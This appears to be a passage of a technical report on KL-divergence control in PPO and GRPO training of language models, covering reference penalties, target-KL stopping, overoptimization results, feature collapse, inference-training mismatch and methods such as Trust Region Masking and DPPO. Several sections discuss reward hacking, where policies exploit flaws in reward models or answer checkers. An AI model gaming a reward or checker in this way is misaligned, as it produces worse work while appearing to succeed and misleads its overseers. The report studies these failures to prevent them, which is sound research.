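Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the current policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The average of the bracketed term over the current policy's responses is the KL from the current policy to the reference model. This is the opposite order to the KL used for early stopping, so responses the policy has become more likely to produce raise this KL more than those it has become less likely to produce.

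Because the reference model never changes, the penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from it. In the Gaussian example, suppose the score rises by one point for each standard deviation the mean moves, and β is 0.5. After a shift of x standard deviations, the score minus the penalty is x − 0.25x². This peaks at x = 2, where the KL is 2, and training settles there whether it runs for 100 updates or 10,000. With early stopping at a KL of 0.01 and no penalty, the mean would move 14 standard deviations in 100 updates and keep going. With both, early stopping limits the speed, so the mean takes about 14 updates to reach x = 2, and the penalty stops it from moving further.

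Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, plotted the two kinds of drift separately. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using a method related to PPO. With a reference penalty, the KL between consecutive policies stayed bounded even in runs where the penalty was weak and the policy eventually overoptimized, meaning that it kept raising the reward model's score while the quality of its summaries fell.

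In other runs they replaced the reference penalty with a bonus for randomness. The KL between consecutive policies then kept rising, and on the 2.8-billion-parameter model even a clipping range of 0.0001 did not prevent this rise or overoptimization. A KL stop might have kept individual updates small, but unlike the reference penalty, it would not have pulled the policy back towards the reference model. They ran each setting only once, though the differences were large.

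### Two settings called target KL

Library settings and logs use similar names for the two kinds of drift. In verl, a library for training language models, `target_kl` is a setting for the reference penalty rather than for early stopping. According to verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* page, it belongs to a controller that adjusts β to keep the KL from the reference model near a target, much as PPO's adaptive penalty does for the old policy. The setting has an effect only if the user adds the penalty to the reward, which is off by default, and chooses the adaptive controller instead of a fixed coefficient.

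TRL, Hugging Face's library for the same purpose, logs both quantities. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page warns that they are not the same.

| Name | Library | Policy used for comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `target_kl` | Stable-Baselines3 | old policy | ends the updates on a batch |
| `algorithm.kl_ctrl.target_kl` | verl | reference model | sets the KL at which β stays the same |
| `policy/approxkl_avg` | TRL | old policy | logged for monitoring |
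| `objective/kl` | TRL | reference model | logged for monitoring |

A value suited to one `target_kl` would be far too small or too large for the other. A target of 0.01 is ordinary for a single update, but as a target for the distance from the reference model it would allow almost no learning over the whole run. A target of several units is plausible for the reference model, particularly if the KL covers a whole response rather than a single token, but a stopping threshold that high would never trigger.

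The word "drift" is also ambiguous. *OR Else* (2026) proposes an alternative to clipping and names "cumulative policy drift" as the main problem it leaves unsolved. However, it measures that drift against the policy that collected the current batch, which makes it what this report calls update drift.

### Stopping a whole run at a KL budget

A program can limit accumulated drift without a penalty by ending the entire run once the KL between the current policy and the initial one exceeds a budget. It measures this KL and saves a copy of the policy after each iteration. Stopping individual updates early cannot replace this budget, because small updates can still add up to exceed it. If the budget is 10 and each update has a KL of 0.01, a policy that always moves in one direction exceeds the budget after 32 updates, while one that moves at random takes about 1,000.

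Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a run uses up its KL. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold reward. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then trained a policy with PPO to maximize a proxy's score. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

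R = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The gold reward rises at first, peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and then falls, while the proxy's score continues to rise. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

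Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with reference penalties of different strengths. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same for all of them, but the penalty raised the proxy's score, which widened the gap between the two. A stronger penalty affected the gold reward only by making the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like early stopping, which here means ending the whole run, unlike the target-KL rule. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

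They make one observation in favour of limiting individual updates. PPO already discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, which makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on KL from the initial policy, though they do not know why. A KL stop could conceivably have a similar benefit, but they did not test one.

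The right KL budget is hard to know in advance. Çağatan and Akgün found that a KL that was harmless for their smallest and largest models coincided with severe overoptimization in the middle one. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can increase KL through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Other stopping rules for whole runs avoid a fixed budget:

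- *EvalStop* (2026) ends an RLHF run after its evaluation score has fallen several times in a row and keeps the best saved policy. This responds directly to declining quality, but it requires an evaluation that the policy is not also exploiting.
- Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, end trial runs early while searching for good training settings. One of their tests stops a trial if the KL from the reference model rises by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row. The others respond to falling or zero reward. Without these tests, the accuracy of the final model dropped from 88.2% to 86.4%, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the KL test from the rest.

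Another option is to replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. This assumes that the stage distances add up, as in the one-way case, and that α and β stay the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the approach in simulation. Overoptimization decreased from stage to stage, though the improvement began to level off after three. The most robust choice was to restart each stage from the original policy, which resets accumulated drift to zero but is somewhat less flexible.

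### Exploiting a faulty reward at a small KL

Even a strict limit on accumulated drift may not prevent a policy from exploiting a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and proves that whether such a limit works depends on how often the error is extreme. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model, yet their responses are no better than the reference model's.

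Suppose the reference model produces a response with a reward error of t with probability 1/t². An error of 1,000,000 then occurs once in a trillion responses. A new policy that produces such a response once in 100,000 raises the average reward by 10, but its KL from the reference model is only about 0.00015 because the two behave identically almost all the time. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, a light tail, the same gain would require a much larger KL. For example, to gain 10 points from responses with an error of 1,000, the policy would have to produce them 1% of the time, at a KL of about 10.

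Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can make the best policy's true value as high as desired. They doubt that real errors are independent. They also conjecture, based on a toy model, that with heavy-tailed errors and a fixed cap on the KL, the true value would probably end up close to the reference model's.

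Two open reward models gave mostly light-tailed scores to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. A search for texts with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and result in a KL divergence of 13. Extreme reward errors therefore do not seem to explain the overoptimization seen in practice. The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist near the reference model. PPO would have to sample one of the rare high-scoring responses before it could learn to favour them.

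Exploitation does not require extreme errors if the reference model already makes the mistake occasionally. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies rewards from automatic answer checkers, explains that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Exploitation is sure to stay rare only if it is rare in the reference model and the KL is small. For example, if 1% of the reference model's answers exploit a flaw in the checker, a policy that gives only such answers can have a KL of just ln 100, or about 4.6.

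A stronger penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the penalty had been reducing exploitation, but the penalty kept the policy close to the reference model's mixture of good and bad answers.

For these reasons, some recent work focuses on the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last resort because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward itself. It also notes that some large training runs with rule-based rewards have succeeded without a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes penalizing the size of the policy gradient instead of KL divergence, to steer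 training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate.

### Feature collapse in long runs

Long runs can also fail when the reward is correct. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied how PPO's policy networks change during training on six Atari games and four simulated robotics tasks. They examined the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The final layer uses these features to compute the action probabilities. They measured the features' variety by feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the features.

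In most of the tasks, the rank declined during training. In three of the six games and three of the four robotics tasks, the rank and the policy's performance eventually collapsed together. In the Atari collapses, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, and the policy gave the same nearly random action probabilities in every state. The network had also lost much of its ability to learn, so it did not recover.

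The collapse came sooner with more passes over each batch, but it also happened with the standard four passes when training continued long enough. Moalla and colleagues saw it in runs of 200 million steps on Phoenix, a shooting game. Narrowing the clipping range did not reliably delay the collapse.

Clipping became less effective as the features deteriorated, and average ratios fell far below the lower clipping limit. This happened because clipping treats each sample separately, while a network with few working features can hardly change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others. Suppose only one feature still works, with a value of 1 in state X and 3 in state Y, and the policy chooses between two actions at 50:50 in both. Training on X alone until its ratio reaches the limit of 1.2 moves the probabilities there to 60:40. The same weight change moves them to 77:23 in Y, a ratio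 of 1.54, and clipping Y's own sample would not prevent this.

Moalla and colleagues did not test target-KL stopping. They used clipped PPO with a fixed number of passes, and their listed settings include no KL target. A KL stop would have helped in the two-state example, where the mean KL after the update is about 0.10, because a threshold of 0.015 would have ended the update much earlier. Stopping also reduces the number of passes, which might delay the collapse. It prevented a collapse in Dossa's runs with 80 passes, but those runs lasted only 2 million steps, and Dossa did not measure the features.

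A KL stop may not be enough. The features deteriorate gradually over many updates, and the KL measures only the action probabilities, so the features can get worse while every update stays below the threshold. After a collapse the policy barely changes, so the KL estimate would be low and the stop would not trigger. A user who watched only the KL could mistake a collapsed policy for a stable one.

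Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) worked most consistently of the remedies in these experiments. It penalizes how much an update changes the inputs to the units of the last hidden layer. On the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised the feature rank, reduced the excess in the ratios and kept performance from collapsing during the runs. Like early stopping, it compares the new policy only with the old one. Limiting individual updates can therefore help with a problem that builds up over a long run, at least if the limit acts on the part of the network that is deteriorating.

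## Target-KL stopping in language-model training

When PPO trains a language model, each action is a token, which is a word or word fragment. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an episode is one response, and the reward usually comes only at the end. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and a long response contains thousands of tokens.

Many runs now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no critic. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. It keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping, so a KL stop would work the same way as in PPO.

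### KL per token and KL per response

KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so a mean KL of 0.01 per token comes to about 41 nats over 4,096 tokens (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). A KL of 0.01 at one token is as large as a shift from 50:50 to 57:43 between two options, while 41 nats over the whole response means that a response written by the old policy is typically about 6 × 10¹⁷ times less likely under the new one.

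A KL threshold for a language model is hard to interpret unless we know whether it applies per token or per response. If 0.01 were the limit for the whole response rather than for each token, it would allow an average of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per token, enough to shift a 50:50 choice between two tokens to about 50.1:49.9.

Per-token KL can be averaged in two ways. Suppose a batch holds a response of 100 tokens with a KL of 0.05 at each and a response of 4,000 tokens with a KL of 0.005 at each. The average over all tokens is about 0.006. Averaging within each response first and then across the two gives 0.0275. With a threshold of 0.015, only the second calculation stops the updates.

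The probability ratio can also be computed per token or per response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a GRPO variant that computes one ratio for the whole response.

Long responses make the average per-token KL easier to estimate. A batch of 128 responses with 4,096 tokens each contains about 524,000 sampled actions. At a KL of 0.01, even the noisier k1 estimator has a standard error of only 2% of the true value.

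### How the guarantee weakens with length

Language-model training usually doesn't discount later rewards, so γ is 1 and the factor 1/(1−γ) in TRPO's bound is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version in which the length of the response takes the place of the effective horizon. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such a bound implies for long responses. Suppose a response has T tokens, the reward is between 0 and 1, and the KL is at most δ at every token in every context. The surrogate objective can then misjudge the change in expected reward by at most

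T(T−1) × δ

The length is squared because, at each token, the two policies may already have diverged at any earlier token. With T = 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit on the error is 1,677, which is uninformative because the expected reward can't change by more than 1. At 100 tokens, the same δ gives a limit of 0.99. To bring the limit below 1 at 4,096 tokens, δ would have to be under 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 250,000 times smaller than a stopping threshold of 0.015.

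Li and colleagues prove several tighter bounds. These are the limits for the same T and δ:

| Bound | How it limits the difference between the texts so far | Growth with length | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | adds the largest total variation at each token | T² | 1,677 |
| Coupling | does the same, but never goes above 1 | T, for long responses | 114 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | adds the KLs, then converts the sum to total variation | T^1.5 | 35 |
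| Mixed | uses the KL of the whole response | T | 8.2 |

The Pinsker-Marginal bound improves on the classical one because per-token KLs add up along the response. After t−1 tokens, the KL between the two policies' distributions over the text so far is at most (t−1)δ, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most √((t−1)δ/2). This limit grows with the square root of the number of tokens rather than linearly.

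The Mixed figure assumes a KL of only 0.01 for the whole response. If every token had a KL of 10⁻⁴, the total would be 0.41 and the Mixed bound would be 52, worse than Pinsker-Marginal. The Mixed bound therefore helps when a few tokens account for most of the KL. Measuring total variation directly, instead of inferring it from the KL, lowers the best figure to 4.1 in the paper's example.

Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but its value of 4.1 is still four times the largest possible reward. The main improvement is that the Pinsker-Marginal bound falls below 1 at a δ of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 50 times the value that the classical bound requires. Ordinary stopping thresholds are still thousands of times too high. They also limit the mean KL, whereas these bounds depend on the largest KL in any context.

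Qi and colleagues also give a bound based on averages:

change in expected reward ≥ L − 4ξS

Here L is the surrogate objective, measured as a gain over the old policy, ξ is the largest absolute reward, and S is the expected sum of the total variations along a response. A program could estimate S from a batch. However, as with the bound behind ESPO, making the update smaller doesn't help, because L is at most 2ξS and so the penalty is always at least twice the gain.

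### One gradient step per batch

Early stopping needs several gradient steps on the same batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that PPO and GRPO often take only one when they train language models. Early stopping then has no effect, because the KL is zero before that step and no steps on the batch remain to cancel after it. Clipping doesn't affect that step either. KLE-Rollback could still undo it, but would have to run the new policy on the batch again to measure the KL.

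Some projects take more steps. The same textbook reports 16 gradient steps per batch for DAPO, a method based on GRPO. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open language models, used four update iterations per batch for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter version, to keep training stable. A stopping rule is meant to make this kind of adjustment automatically, so it could be useful in runs like these.

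Early stopping could also waste computing time in language-model training. If a program splits the batch into 16 minibatches and takes one step on each, stopping after eight steps discards half the responses before the model has trained on them. Generating those responses may have taken much of the run's computing time.

### When the generating and training software disagree

Target-KL stopping also assumes that the KL is zero before the first gradient step. Large training systems often break this assumption because they run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang writes the responses quickly, and a training framework such as Megatron or PyTorch FSDP computes the gradients. Li and colleagues describe three reasons why the two can assign different probabilities to the same token:

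- The programs use different number formats and add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Each error is tiny, but the errors compound over a long response.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which ones it picks, and the probabilities can then change drastically.
- Some systems keep training while the inference engine is still writing with older weights.

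Only the third involves a difference in weights. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs using identical weights for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. The probability ratios of unlikely tokens varied widely, but the total variation was more stable.

Suppose a routing change lowers the probability of the most likely token from 0.9 in the inference engine to 0.001 in the training framework, which gives a KL of about 5.9 at that position. If this happened at one token in 390, the mean KL would reach 0.015 before any training. The rule would then stop every update before its first step, as it did with dropout.

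The effect can also be much smaller. Li and colleagues successfully trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, while discarding every response whose mean KL was above 0.001. If most responses stayed under that limit, the mismatch was far too small to trigger a stop at 0.015.

If a program recomputes the old policy's probabilities in the training framework before the first step, the KL starts at zero and measures only the change due to learning. Qi and colleagues found that this can be harmful. When they changed a stable version of their method, described below, to measure divergence from the recomputed probabilities instead of the inference engine's, the mismatch grew during training and performance collapsed. They recommend using the inference engine's probabilities, which also avoids the recomputation and saves about 25% of the training compute.

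The experiment tested individual tokens, so it doesn't show directly how a batch-wide stop would behave. But it suggests that a stop based on recomputed probabilities would miss a growing mismatch. A stop based on the inference engine's probabilities could detect the mismatch, but cancelling gradient steps wouldn't fix a difference caused by software. Stopping does help if the mismatch comes from old weights, because the next batch can use newer ones.

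### Dropping responses instead of stopping the batch

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which removes individual responses from the update. Before each gradient step, the program computes the exact KL between the inference engine's stored output distribution and the current model's at every token. If the largest KL in a response exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient. The program still divides by the original number of responses, so dropping some doesn't give the others more weight.

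They drop the whole response because its reward depends on all its tokens. They also argue that clipping makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a numerical difference changes the routing and raises a token's probability from 0.001 in the inference engine to 0.9 in the training framework. (The paper gives these probabilities in the opposite order, which would make the ratio 1/900 instead of 900.) If the advantage is negative, PPO doesn't clip a ratio this high, so the gradient for that token is 900 times its usual size.

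A batch-wide KL stop and Trust Region Masking react to different problems. Take a batch of 128 responses with 4,096 tokens each:

- If a single token has a KL of 5.9, the batch's mean KL rises by only 0.00001. A stop at 0.015 ignores it, while masking with a threshold of 0.05 drops that response and keeps the other 127.
- If every token has a KL of 0.02, the stop ends the updates, while masking with the same threshold keeps every response.

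Li and colleagues also tested a version that drops a response when its *mean* KL is too high. This is close to applying target-KL stopping to each response separately. As the policy moves, more responses cross the threshold, and once all of them have, the gradient is zero and learning on that batch stops.

Masking by the largest KL is biased against long responses, because they have more tokens that can fail the test. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking drops about 5% of 500-token responses and 34% of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length. Storing full distributions also takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, a 4,096-token response needs about 0.8 gigabytes. When the full distributions aren't available, Li and colleagues suggest estimating KL from the sampled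 tokens, using k3 for averages.

The theoretical guarantee requires the KL to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking can't ensure this. Masking drops responses only when the condition fails, and then the bound doesn't apply even to the responses that remain. They still consider masking useful because it removes the most damaging samples from the gradient, and because the share of responses that pass indicates whether the condition is plausible. They recommend keeping that share above 70%.

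They tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, using vLLM to generate responses and FSDP to train. They measured the mismatch as the gap between the two programs' average log-probabilities for each response. Clipping the ratios widened this gap and lowered the score on AIME25, a set of competition problems, compared with leaving them unclipped. Masking kept the gap bounded and the score rising with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest KL or 0.001 on the mean. Thresholds twice as high worked only when combined.

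These results support masking as a practical measure, but they don't show that it provides the guarantee. Even the best bound was uninformative in the worked example above, and the threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the KL in that example.

### Testing the divergence at each token

Qi and colleagues keep the decision at the level of the token but replace the ratio test behind clipping. They describe the ratio that clipping checks as a noisy estimate of the total variation, based only on the one token the old policy chose. With a large vocabulary, the estimate depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with. Two of their examples show this, with the KL added here:

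| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With ε = 0.2, the rare token's probability ratio is far beyond the clipping limit and the common token's is just inside it, but the change to the common token moves 19 times as much probability. (The KL column treats all the other tokens as one group.) Exact KL ranks the two changes correctly, so a KL stop has a better basis than clipping here. Estimates from sampled tokens can still be misleading. If the rare token appears in a minibatch of 6,000 tokens, its k3 value of 94 is enough to push the average above a stopping threshold of 0.015.

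Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), sets a token's gradient to zero if two conditions hold:

1. The update would move the token's ratio further from 1.
2. The divergence between the old and new distributions at that position is above a threshold.

Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so DPPO normally groups all tokens except the sampled one together. The total variation is then the change in the sampled token's probability, and the KL has only two terms. Both are lower bounds on the true values. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately performed about the same.

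Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should therefore approach a perfect score. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed as the mismatch between the two programs grew, even though learning rates in this kind of training are very low, around 10⁻⁶. DPPO kept the mismatch low and achieved nearly perfect scores.

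They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates on negative-advantage tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. These blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too high to prevent the collapse.

This result shows a weakness of batch-wide stopping. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the KL at that position is about 0.55. Changes of this size at 0.5% of tokens raise the mean KL by only 0.003, a fifth of a 0.015 threshold. A KL stop could therefore fail to trigger on the updates that caused the collapse, unless other tokens had also changed.

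In five larger training setups, based on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. On the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO also beat versions of the other methods that replayed the inference engine's routing choices during training to reduce the mismatch. In two experiments with learned reward models, DPPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO. A higher learned reward can reflect overoptimization, but one of the DPPO models also had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality.

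Two other methods from 2026 also base the limit more closely on a measure of divergence. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a KL limit into a separate clipping range for each token. If a token has a probability of 0.08, ordinary clipping with ε = 0.2 lets that probability rise only to 0.096, while BandPO with a KL limit of 0.1 lets it rise to about 0.25. BandPO outperformed clipping on several mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

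*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization*, by Luo, Han and colleagues, replaces hard clipping with a constraint on the variance of the ratios. For small updates this variance is about twice the KL, so the method is close to a KL constraint that acts gradually. The paper reports gains over existing methods on mathematics problems and over PPO on robot control.

### Library support

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, used to offer target-KL stopping for language models. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the PPO trainer in version 0.11.4 had an `early_stopping` option, off by default, that stopped the updates when the KL exceeded `target_kl` by more than 50%. The default target was 1.0, so the default threshold was 1.5.

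The code averages the KL over tokens, using the k1 estimator, so a `target_kl` of 1.5 is an extremely loose limit. It corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to about 99:1 at every token. The trainer also had a `target` setting, 6.0 by default, which was used to adjust the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Hugging Face's code sums the KL from the reference model over each response. For 100-token responses, the stop would allow a single update to reach 150 nats, while `target` was meant to keep the model about 6 nats from the reference model throughout training. To get a typical stopping threshold, a user would have had to lower `target_kl` to about 0.01.

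The test also came late, because the program ran it after each gradient step. A comment in the code incorrectly states that the program skips the step when the KL is too high. As in Spinning Up's TensorFlow version, the estimate describes the policy before that step. The default settings allowed four gradient steps per batch, each on all 128 responses. The first estimate is always zero, so the rule could stop the updates only after the second step, cancelling at most two of the four.

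Hugging Face dropped the option when it replaced the trainer. According to the release notes, version 0.12.0 removed the old PPO trainer and renamed its successor, PPOv2, to PPO. The current trainer, now classed as experimental, has neither `early_stopping` nor `target_kl`. It still makes four passes by default and logs the KL between successive policies, but leaves it to the user to respond. The documentation recommends watching the average ratio, which should stay near 1, and looking for the cause if it reaches values such as 2 or 0.1.

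In verl, `target_kl` is a setting for the reference-model penalty. To limit individual updates, verl offers DPPO with either a KL or a total-variation test. DPPO blocks the gradients of individual tokens but doesn't end the updates on a batch. Other libraries may include a KL stop, and adding one to a custom training loop takes only a few lines of code.

### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared language-model training with and without target-KL stopping, although a small comparison in a larger paper would be easy to miss. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO to clipping and to unrestricted updates, but not to target-KL stopping.

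Chen and colleagues justify their KL check for ending trial runs by arguing that a fast-rising KL usually means the policy is changing too quickly between updates. Target-KL stopping has the same rationale, but their check measures accumulated drift. The closest test of target-KL stopping itself is the version of Trust Region Masking that uses each response's mean KL.

A KL stop may not help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that limits on individual updates matter far less for fine-tuning a language model than for training an agent from scratch. Qi and colleagues saw training collapse without such limits, which suggests that the limits can still be essential, at least when the inference engine and the training framework compute different token probabilities. But the updates responsible were so few that a limit on the batch's mean KL might not have prevented them.

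An informative experiment would take several gradient steps per batch, so that early stopping could skip some of them. It would measure the mean KL per token from the inference engine's probabilities, including its value before the first step. It would compare early stopping with response dropping and DPPO, with thresholds set so that the policy moves equally far on average under each method. It would also count how many generated responses each method leaves unused.
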